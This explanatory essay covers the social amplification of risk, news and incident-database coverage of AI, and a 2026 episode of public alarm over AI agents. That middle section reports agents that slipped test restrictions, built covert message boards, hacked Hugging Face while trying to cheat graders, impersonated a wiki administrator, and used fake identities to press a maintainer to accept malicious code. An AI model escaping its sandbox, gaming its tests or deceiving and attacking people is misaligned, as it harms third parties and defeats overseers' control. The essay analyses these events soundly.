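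Some attenuation is unavoidable because nobody can attend to every hazard. But it can also delay protection against common, unremarkable harms.

Journalists' choice of which incidents to report can skew coverage even when every story is accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI causes 1,000 mundane harms and 10 dramatic events in a year, and that journalists report 0.5% of the mundane harms and 80% of the dramatic events. Readers see 5 stories about mundane harms and 8 about dramatic events, so dramatic events make up about 62% of the coverage but only 1% of the cases.

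Whether that coverage is proportionate depends on how much damage each dramatic event did compared with a mundane harm, which readers can't learn by counting stories. If each event did as much damage as 100 mundane harms, the ten events would account for half of all the damage, and 62% of the stories would be only slightly more than their share. If each did as much damage as two mundane harms, they would account for about 2% of the damage.

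Readers can't infer trends from the number of stories either. If mundane harms doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, readers would see 10 stories about them instead of 5. They would also see 10 if the number of harms stayed at 1,000 and editors became twice as likely to cover each one.

### Believing what other people believe

A few reports can grow into a widespread belief through what Kuran and Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People adopt or repeat a belief because others voice it, and each repetition makes it more familiar and so more plausible to the next person.

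Their example begins with Ames, who seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr would normally doubt it but trusts Ames. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but takes it seriously after learning that both Ames and Barr believe it. Douglas then accepts it without much thought, and Entin decides that four friends can't all be wrong. Five people now believe that the dump is dangerous, and at most one of them has looked into it.

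Everyone in this chain acts in good faith. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider such people irrational, because relying on others is often the best option for someone who can't test the soil. The mistake is to count five opinions as five pieces of evidence. Suppose the claim is initially 50% likely to be true, and anyone who checked it would reach the right answer 70% of the time. If five people checked independently and all found danger, the claim would be about 99% likely to be true. If only Ames checked and the other four copied him, it would be only 70% likely. Beliefs formed this way can also collapse quickly, because so little evidence supports them.

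Concern for reputation can drive a cascade too. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express deep concern, to avoid seeming callous in front of frightened residents. Others then take the official's concern as evidence that the spill is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades deliberately. Both activists and businesses do this. Businesses may, for instance, publicise huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits.

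The main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The local government later allowed homes and a school there. In the late 1970s, after newspapers reported residents' fears, Lois Gibbs, who lived there, organised petitions and protests. People who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism. In 1980 somebody leaked a study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and by the time they found it flawed, President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Also in 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion in spending on waste sites over five years.

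Kuran and Sunstein argue that, as of 1999, nobody had proved that the waste posed a significant risk to anyone at Love Canal. But the waste was there, and officials were already drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the publicity helped to pass it. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. They also admit in a footnote that they open with vivid cases to exploit the same mental shortcut in their readers that these campaigns rely on. Because they chose cases that went wrong, their examples can't show how often cascades do harm.

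A cascade can also spread calm. An AI researcher who sees that respected colleagues aren't worried about losing control of AI may conclude there is nothing to worry about, even though those colleagues are taking their cue from one another. In a different laboratory, the same process could spread alarm. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with plenty of their own information may resist a cascade, but AI researchers have little such information about the risk of extinction.

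The best evidence that retelling can itself strengthen a message comes from an experiment described by Jagiello and Hills (2018). Moussaïd and colleagues passed information about a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that this made the risk seem greater. An experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey, but a short chain of volunteers is much simpler than a national debate.

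### What news about AI emphasises

Research on news about AI is mostly descriptive. It can show that journalists and the public talk about different things, but not that the coverage changed anyone's mind.

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) covers 56,468 South Korean articles about generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024 and 68,393 of the most popular reader comments. Kim and Jung used software to group the text by topic. The largest topics in the articles were mainly about business, including robots, computer chips and company profits. Readers also wrote about chip companies, but often to complain about stock-market speculators. Other comments were about game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news.

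Kim and Jung then compared the text with definitions of 22 AI risks and ranked the risks by similarity. For the government's view, they used an earlier analysis of its guidelines. The table gives each risk's place in the three rankings. A dash means the risk was outside the top five.

| Risk | News articles | Reader comments | Government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2nd (0.558) | 1st (0.507) | – |
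| Industry disruption | 3rd (0.518) | 2nd (0.506) | – |
| Governance | 4th (0.510) | 3rd (0.492) | – |
| Cybersecurity | 1st (0.576) | – | – |
| Labour market | – | 4th (0.483) | – |
| Leaks of sensitive information | – | 5th (0.482) | 1st |
| Hallucination | 5th (0.508) | – | 2nd |
| Privacy | – | – | 3rd |
| Intellectual property | – | – | 4th |
| Bias | – | – | 5th |

A *hallucination* is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The figures are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two texts resemble each other, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no resemblance. Kim and Jung conclude that the media and the public perceive the risks differently, and that the media had limited influence on readers.

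The different topics support this conclusion better than the rankings do. Misuse, industry disruption and governance are in the top five for both articles and comments. Kim and Jung treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, which rules out three of the five risks on the readers' list, including the labour market. The scores also measure subject matter rather than worry, so "AI will never take our jobs" could score much like "AI will take all our jobs". People who comment on news sites are also not a representative sample of the country.

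Coverage also differs between countries and political camps. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 31,252 online articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common kind overall but made up a much smaller share of the coverage in India and Israel. Right-leaning US outlets wrote most often about criminals and other malicious users, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harm.

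This too is an association, so editors may be shaping their readers' concerns or giving readers what they already want. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and many of the rest were behind paywalls, so subscription newspapers may be under-represented. The difference in coverage had not produced a large partisan gap by February 2026, when Democrats and Republicans were only six points apart in expecting AI to harm society.

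Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations. People who perceived more hallucination also tended to perceive more media hype about AI. Those who perceived more hype saw more risk and were more willing to share information about it, but they were not more likely to check whether information was true.

If sharing rises with concern and checking does not, false alarms could spread as easily as true ones. But Yao and Xi found associations between people's answers, and the influence could run the other way. People who already fear AI may notice more of its errors and more headlines about them. They may also disagree with journalists about what counts as hype.

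### What incident databases leave out

Governments and researchers use databases of AI incidents to find out what is going wrong. Most of these databases depend on the news, so they mainly contain incidents that news outlets chose to cover. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service groups news articles into events, and language models then identify which events are incidents (actual harm) or hazards (possible harm). The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of all incidents and hazards.

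In December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,500 entries. Some were warnings rather than things that had gone wrong. The entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that superintelligent AI could make asset prices collapse, and a British regulator's advice to banks about weaknesses in cryptography. The monitor classifies both as hazards, so its total can grow when people talk more about AI, even if nothing else happens.

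The same day's list has an entry about AI-assisted attacks on Canadian government networks, and another that combines what appear to be the same attacks with a test on a simulated network in Britain. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later ones may end up as a separate event, so some double counting is likely. A story that stays in the news for weeks could therefore produce several entries, while a harm reported in one local newspaper produces one at most.

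According to the OECD, AI incidents and hazards have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can happen if AI news as a whole is growing faster. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

Shifts between topics are just as hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some gained a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. These trends in attention could reflect changes in harm, in journalists' interests or in competition from other stories. An analysis by the AI Incident Database, a separate collection, found that robots were among the most prominent topics from 2015 to 2018, but coverage of them then fell sharply. The analysis suggests that journalists had moved on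 to other topics, although robots might also have become safer.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. TIME cites an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate it would have produced about 160,000 in a day. A database that groups reports by event could record them all as one incident, the same as a single fake photograph of an actor.

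Harm to workers is especially hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined the 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database in August 2024. The database had no filter for incidents involving workers, so Ledford searched the news reports for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "scheduling", then read the results. Only 57 incidents, or 8%, clearly involved the effects of AI at work.

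The OECD monitor's category for workers returned 600 US incidents and hazards from January 2023 to August 2024, but 35% were about future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. Many concerned arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. The news is much less likely to cover an algorithm cutting a warehouse worker's shifts than one copying a film star's face.

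Ledford's study shows that a low count in a database is weak evidence of low harm. This affects experts as well as the public, because an official who consults a database may think it is free of the media's biases. The study doesn't show that missing data changed any policy, or that AI harms workers more than the databases suggest. Showing that AI does more harm would take a separate source, such as employment records or a survey of workers.

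### Criticisms of the framework, and a test

Kasperson and colleagues regard the social response to a hazard as part of the risk, since the money and trust that Americans lost after Three Mile Island were real losses that a count of deaths would leave out. They deny that each hazard has a true level of risk which society then exaggerates or plays down, although the word "amplification" seems to imply this. Amplification can also correct a technical assessment that was too narrow.

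This reply is only partly convincing. Researchers can measure how much coverage an event gets without knowing how dangerous it was, but they can't say that deer collisions get too little attention without knowing how many people they kill. Kasperson and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they describe radon as a significant hazard that draws little public interest. With good records, researchers could also compare public concern about deepfake fraud with the harm it does. But experts disagree enormously about the danger of losing human control of AI, so anyone who calls public concern about it "amplified" is taking a side in that disagreement.

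The framework also predicts little. If an event causes an uproar, a researcher can afterward call it amplified, and if nobody notices it, attenuated. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict the reaction to a new risk. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) still called it a conceptual framework 24 years later. Its defenders can reply that a good list of places to look is useful even without predictions. The idea of signal value also includes a testable claim that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more concern than a deadlier one in a familiar system.

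*Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test. Bryce and colleagues collected 271,854 articles about risks of every kind, published by 17 US news outlets between 2000 and 2021. They then looked for days with unusually heavy coverage, after adjusting for seasons and long-term trends, rather than starting from a famous scare as most earlier studies did. They counted a story as a "signal event" if it dominated at least two such days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each.

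Only 14 events qualified, accounting for about 3% of the articles and staying in the news for an average of 40 days. Studies of famous scares are therefore a poor guide to ordinary news about risk. The method also partly addresses the complaint about true levels of risk, because it compares an event's coverage with other coverage rather than with the event's danger.

It is much less useful for prediction, because it identifies events only afterwards. Most of the 14 events were also enormous in their own right, including the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina and the 2008 financial crisis, and five were about COVID-19. Kasperson and colleagues had wanted to explain large reactions to small events, and these cases provide little evidence about that. Bryce and colleagues also did not measure public opinion, so they tested only how the media behave.

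One study found good evidence of one kind of attenuation in 2020, when the opioid crisis and women's health received less attention as COVID-19 took over the news. The timing suggests that the pandemic crowded them out, although this kind of study can't rule out other causes. Everyday AI harms could lose coverage in the same way during a war, an election or a more dramatic AI story.

Another objection is that the framework is older than social media. It can accommodate a viral post, because it allows for word of mouth and treats everyone who passes on a story as an amplification station. But Kasperson and colleagues were writing when a few editors decided what most people heard about distant events, and recommendation algorithms now do much of the selecting. Kim and Jung cite a 2024 study of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that put more emphasis on AI as a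 threat to society tended to get more views and comments. This is only an association, but it gives video makers a reason to emphasise danger. Neither the American study nor the Korean one included social media, so they can't show how a story spreads when it reaches millions of people before any journalist has written about it.

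## How incidents with AI agents became a national alarm in 2026

Alarm over AI agents went through most of these stages within a few months in 2026. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer with little or no supervision. In July, agents that two organisations were testing attacked outside companies and people. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, were calling for slower progress, and pollsters were asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity.

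The attacks did little damage, so the alarm seems to reflect their high signal value. But the strongest reaction came seven weeks after the main disclosure and followed a resignation, which complicates that explanation.

### The two July tests

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, and from about 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did it while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

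Much of the attack did not help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected the grading software to check how they had found those answers. The software did not check this, so days of further hacking added nothing to their scores.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, who had expected to find a few escaped agents. Instead, about 1,200 agents had found a forbidden way to communicate, and about 700 of them had worked together against Hugging Face. They left more than 70,000 messages and files for one another in less than a week.

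The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

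AISI had given these agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told them to leave real people alone, so the agents had not escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

At first, AISI could not say how far the model had understood that its targets were real. The institute later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

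### Attenuation inside OpenAI

Before the public heard anything, OpenAI had failed to act effectively on its own early warnings. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that it had reached the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity disabled some internal software, and on 5 July the security team opened an investigation. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the software, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

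This was attenuation among experts, with no journalists involved. One team had seen the warning signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not understood them. OpenAI estimates that its current automated system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody was running such a system on these tests. The signs were easier to recognise in hindsight.

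### How "rogue" entered the story

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. A day later, in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". OpenAI's written statement did not contain the word "rogue", but the word soon became the usual label, as in Scientific American's coverage of AISI's report, *AI agents went rogue again*.

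Glyn Moody of Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides the issues that matter. Moody still takes the incidents seriously and describes another, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and imitated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about it for months before the public did.

The word "rogue" is only partly accurate. No human directed the attacks, which is the alarming part. But "rogue" also suggests that the agents had turned against their makers, when they were pursuing a goal their makers had given them, a high test score. Kasperson and colleagues expected a word's associations to affect how strongly the public reacts to an incident, and "rogue" brings many films to mind.

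Repetition probably added to the alarm. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a different model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic announced break-outs by its own models about a week later. Several escapes within weeks look more like a pattern than bad luck, although companies are also more likely to search for incidents of their own after reading about a rival's.

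The incident quickly reached Congress, where two members cited it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It gave them a vivid illustration for a proposal that already existed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*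 (2026). But on 4 June Anthropic had already proposed a coordinated way to pause development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so the idea predates the July incidents.

Through August most of the new information was technical. Few members of the public are likely to have read Hugging Face's 23-page account, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared to a "sci-fi novel". In its fuller account, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

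### A resignation reaches 100 million people

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

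Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

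Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This personal estimate was more than twice the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or a comparable loss of human power. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so critics could not dismiss the reply as a former employee's complaint.

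Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He had considered a pause premature in 2023, but two developments changed his mind, according to Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had occurred in July. The intrusion therefore contributed to the September alarm, partly by persuading an insider whom journalists were certain to quote.

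Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for a slower pace. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed stopping development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

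By then the press was covering the alarm itself as news. On 12 September, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries boiling over in offices and at dinner tables. This description is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement of the national mood.

One possible reason news of the resignation spread further than news of the break-in by hundreds of AI agents is that readers need some knowledge of computer security to judge the break-in, but almost none to understand a person giving up a career out of fear. The resignation also set a researcher against two famous companies, and Kasperson and colleagues expected dispute and drama to strengthen public reactions. Nobody has tested either explanation on this case.

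### What the claim lost on the way

Coxon had warned that *some* people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. On 17 September, Brown (2026) published *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a story for American local television stations. Its summary dropped the headline's "some" and said that "people in the artificial intelligence industry" were saying AI could "exterminate humanity within the decade".

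The timeframes also became unclear. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, to about 2036, while Coxon's warning concerned the end of the decade, less than five years away, and "within the decade" can mean either. "Could" fits a probability of 0.1% as well as one of 50%, so a viewer who heard only that AI could exterminate humanity learned almost nothing about how likely the speaker thought it was.

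Some accounts also misstated Coxon's career. *Fortune*'s headline referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic, although the article itself correctly divided those years between OpenAI and Anthropic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon spent most of that time at OpenAI. Marcus also describes attempts to weaken the message by discrediting Coxon, including false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative.

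Marcus complains that journalists rarely distinguished what was true in Coxon's statements from what was speculative, or noted the subjects on which Coxon had no special knowledge. Hugh Linehan (2026) made a similar criticism in his *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, whose summary called readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

### A control problem or a badly secured test?

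Experts disagreed about what the July incidents meant. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki on 6 September as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. In its August report, OpenAI similarly treated the intrusion as evidence that people could lose control of AI systems.

Others thought this was greatly exaggerated. On 16 September *Business Insider* published interviews with several of them, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said the debate had drifted too far into science fiction and that the Hugging Face attack was essentially an agent carrying out a cybersecurity task in a poorly secured test environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, said many of today's risks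 come from people using AI for harmful ends, and that many people confuse this with AI that sets its own goals.

OpenAI's findings support Gomez on one point. The company had not applied the protections it gives customers' versions of its models. When it later tested models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Ordinary users were therefore in much less danger than the word "rogue" implied.

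Poor security let the agents out, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked another company. OpenAI found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing off-limits systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and did it anyway, while others wrote the same and stopped. A better sandbox (an isolated computer for tests) would have contained this behaviour but not removed its cause.

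Schmidhuber's distinction is useful, but the July incidents fall between the two cases. The agents had not invented their goal, because people had given them a hacking task. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target or asked Mythos 5 to deceive a software maintainer, so neither incident was misuse if "misuse" means that a person intended the harm.

Other researchers in the *Business Insider* article were responding to the prediction of extinction rather than explaining the events of July. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has worked on engineering viruses, noted that someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to assemble it in a laboratory and test whether it spreads. More generally, an AI system needs access to equipment, money, computers or people before it can do physical harm. This is a strong objection to any argument that goes straight from clever software to human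 extinction. AISI's incident weakens the objection slightly, because an agent tried, unsuccessfully, to deceive people into acting for it.

A third group distrusted the industry's motives. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Coxon denied that his warning was marketing.

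Much of this disagreement is about the future. People who expect sandboxes and monitoring to keep up with the models can treat the July incidents as a painful lesson in security, while those who expect the models to become too capable for these defences will see them as a sign of worse to come. The incidents can't settle which group is right, because the failures had known remedies but experienced engineers had not applied them in time. People can also reject predictions of extinction and still consider AI dangerous. Marcus dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but warns of many real risks, and a law professor whom *Business Insider* interviewed thought that doubts about extinction were no reason to leave AI unregulated.

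### What happened to public opinion

Americans were uneasy about AI well before July. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found more concern than excitement. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and only 2% said too slowly.

In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, after the incidents, the resignation and the calls to slow down, the figure was almost the same, at 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This comparison is the best test of whether the alarm changed minds.

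The polls show no surge, but they don't rule out a small rise. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, chance could move the difference between them by about four points in either direction, so the true figure could have risen by as much as two points or fallen by as much as six.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of its online panel from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Another YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, gives figures for a longer period.

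| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | – | 73% |
| More concerned about people using AI to do harm (Quinnipiac) | – | 52% |
| More concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm (Quinnipiac) | – | 33% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
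| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Quinnipiac and YouGov results are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who already expected AI to make daily life worse in March, and who came to fear extinction by September, would have answered Quinnipiac's first question the same way both times. At least 20% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, since 73% had the first concern and only 53% expected such harm. These people may like what AI does for them now but worry about what it will become.

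The polls also cover different periods. YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, while Quinnipiac's covers about six months. Concern could have grown a lot over three years but hardly at all in the last one. The rise YouGov found is also concentrated among liberals. If they make up a quarter of the population, a 19-point increase among them adds only about five points to the national figure.

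The difference in samples matters less. YouGov (2026) uses an opt-in panel and Quinnipiac does not, so the *levels* in their surveys are hard to compare. But when a pollster compares its own results over time, any constant error in its method largely cancels out.

The YouGov trend also suggests that AI is becoming more partisan than the small gap in Pew's February survey implied. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. YouGov's trend has only two dates, so the shift may have begun long before Coxon resigned.

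### What people were afraid of

Newspapers had been writing about autonomous agents for two months, but more Americans were worried about people, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's poll. That result is closer to Schmidhuber's view of the danger than to the headlines. It also matches the German survey in which the public rated criminal misuse as the highest risk. Respondents to the Quinnipiac poll may have had company executives in mind as well as criminals, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

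Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 52% were more worried about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents, at least 25% must have held both views. Quinnipiac did not ask what threat they had in mind, but many of them may have been imagining a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon, or a government with an AI-controlled army, rather than a machine that nobody could stop.

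News reports on other September polls made it harder to tell what people believed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, a weaker claim.

### Experts as the source of the alarm

Experts were on both sides of the AI alarm of 2026, whereas the reaction to Three Mile Island set a frightened public against calm specialists. OpenAI described its own accident as a warning shot, employees of AI companies signed petitions, and Anthropic's head of alignment research gave the most alarming probability. The people trying to calm the debate were also mostly experts. Meanwhile, the public's answer to Quinnipiac's question about daily life barely changed.

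Several insiders raised the alarm at once, but their warnings may not be independent evidence. They talk to one another and read the same internal reports, so the alarm could partly have spread from one to the next. But some of them had seen the systems first-hand, and not all of them were following Coxon. Amodei and Pachocki had signed the July statement, and Pachocki had publicly called for voluntary slowdowns before the resignation. Coxon seems to have drawn outsiders' attention to a worry that some insiders already had.

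How much the episode changed public opinion is unknown. Between March and late September, Americans also heard about new models, job losses and politicians' plans for AI. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults were growing more concerned, particularly about jobs. Their report came out in August, before anyone outside the industry was likely to have heard of Coxon. Comparing a March poll with a September one would not separate the episode's effect from these other influences. Ipsos's October survey asked a different question, so it can't show whether the alarm lasted.

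Better evidence would need a different design. A pollster who happened to ask the same question every day in early September could compare answers from just before and just after the 8th. Researchers could also show Coxon's posts to a randomly chosen half of their respondents and compare the two halves. This experiment would measure the effect of reading the posts once, but not of hearing about them for two weeks from newsreaders, colleagues and relatives.

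## When warnings from insiders are believed

Outsiders can rarely check an insider's warning about AI, so they judge it by what they know about the person giving it. When researchers and chief executives said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, some listeners took it as a confession and others as a way to promote AI.

### What makes a warning credible

Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, divide trust in a source into five parts: competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and goodwill. Whether people believe an insider also depends on what the insider loses by giving the warning and whether others reached the same conclusion independently.

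An insider's competence is narrower than their job title suggests. An engineer who watched an AI agent break into another company's computers is an excellent witness to that event, but may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the next ten years. Honesty has to be judged separately from competence, since sincere people are often wrong. Giving up a salary or shares in order to speak is mainly evidence of honesty, because someone who does so probably believes what they are saying. Agreement among insiders helps only if they haven't simply adopted their colleagues' views.

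Vagueness makes these warnings harder to judge. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) criticises a post by Gary Marcus that listed a report of AI agents getting into bank accounts alongside cyberattacks in Japan that may have involved AI, which Lawson thinks blurs fact and speculation. Marcus had made a similar complaint about coverage of Coxon a month earlier, so sceptics about extinction can evidently blur the two as well.

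### How far a warning should move a listener

The water-treatment example relied on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which applies equally to warnings. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous, and then an insider warns that it is. How much the listener should revise that estimate depends on how often insiders would give such a warning if the system were dangerous, and how often they would give it if the system were not.

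Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not. If insiders warn about 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones, there will be 80 justified warnings and 180 unjustified ones. A listener who hears a warning should therefore put the chance of danger at 80 in 260, or about 31%.

A more cynical listener thinks that alarm is good for business or brings favourable rules, and so expects insiders to warn about 70% of safe systems. That makes 630 unjustified warnings. The chance that a system is dangerous after a warning is then 80 in 710, or about 11%, so the warning barely changes this listener's estimate.

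Now suppose that the insider resigns and gives up valuable shares to speak. Fewer insiders would do this even if the danger were real, say 50%, and hardly any would do it if there were no danger, say 5%. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, there would be 50 justified warnings and 45 unjustified ones, so a warning would raise the chance of danger to about 53%.

| What the listener assumes | Insiders warn if the danger is real | Insiders warn if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
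|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insiders are fairly reliable | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Alarm pays | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| Warning is costly | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

A warning is most persuasive when insiders have a lot to lose by giving it, but that is also when they are least likely to speak up if something is wrong. Their silence is then less reassuring, since half of those who know about a real danger will keep quiet.

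Independent warnings are persuasive if the listener trusts the sources. Two separate warnings from fairly reliable insiders would raise belief from 10% to 64%, but if one insider was only repeating the other, belief would reach just 31%, the same as after a single warning. A cynic would need ten independent warnings to reach about 30%. Someone who dismisses the tenth warning may therefore be reasoning well from a low opinion of the people giving it. Persuading them would take evidence that those people are more reliable than they think, rather than a more forceful warning.

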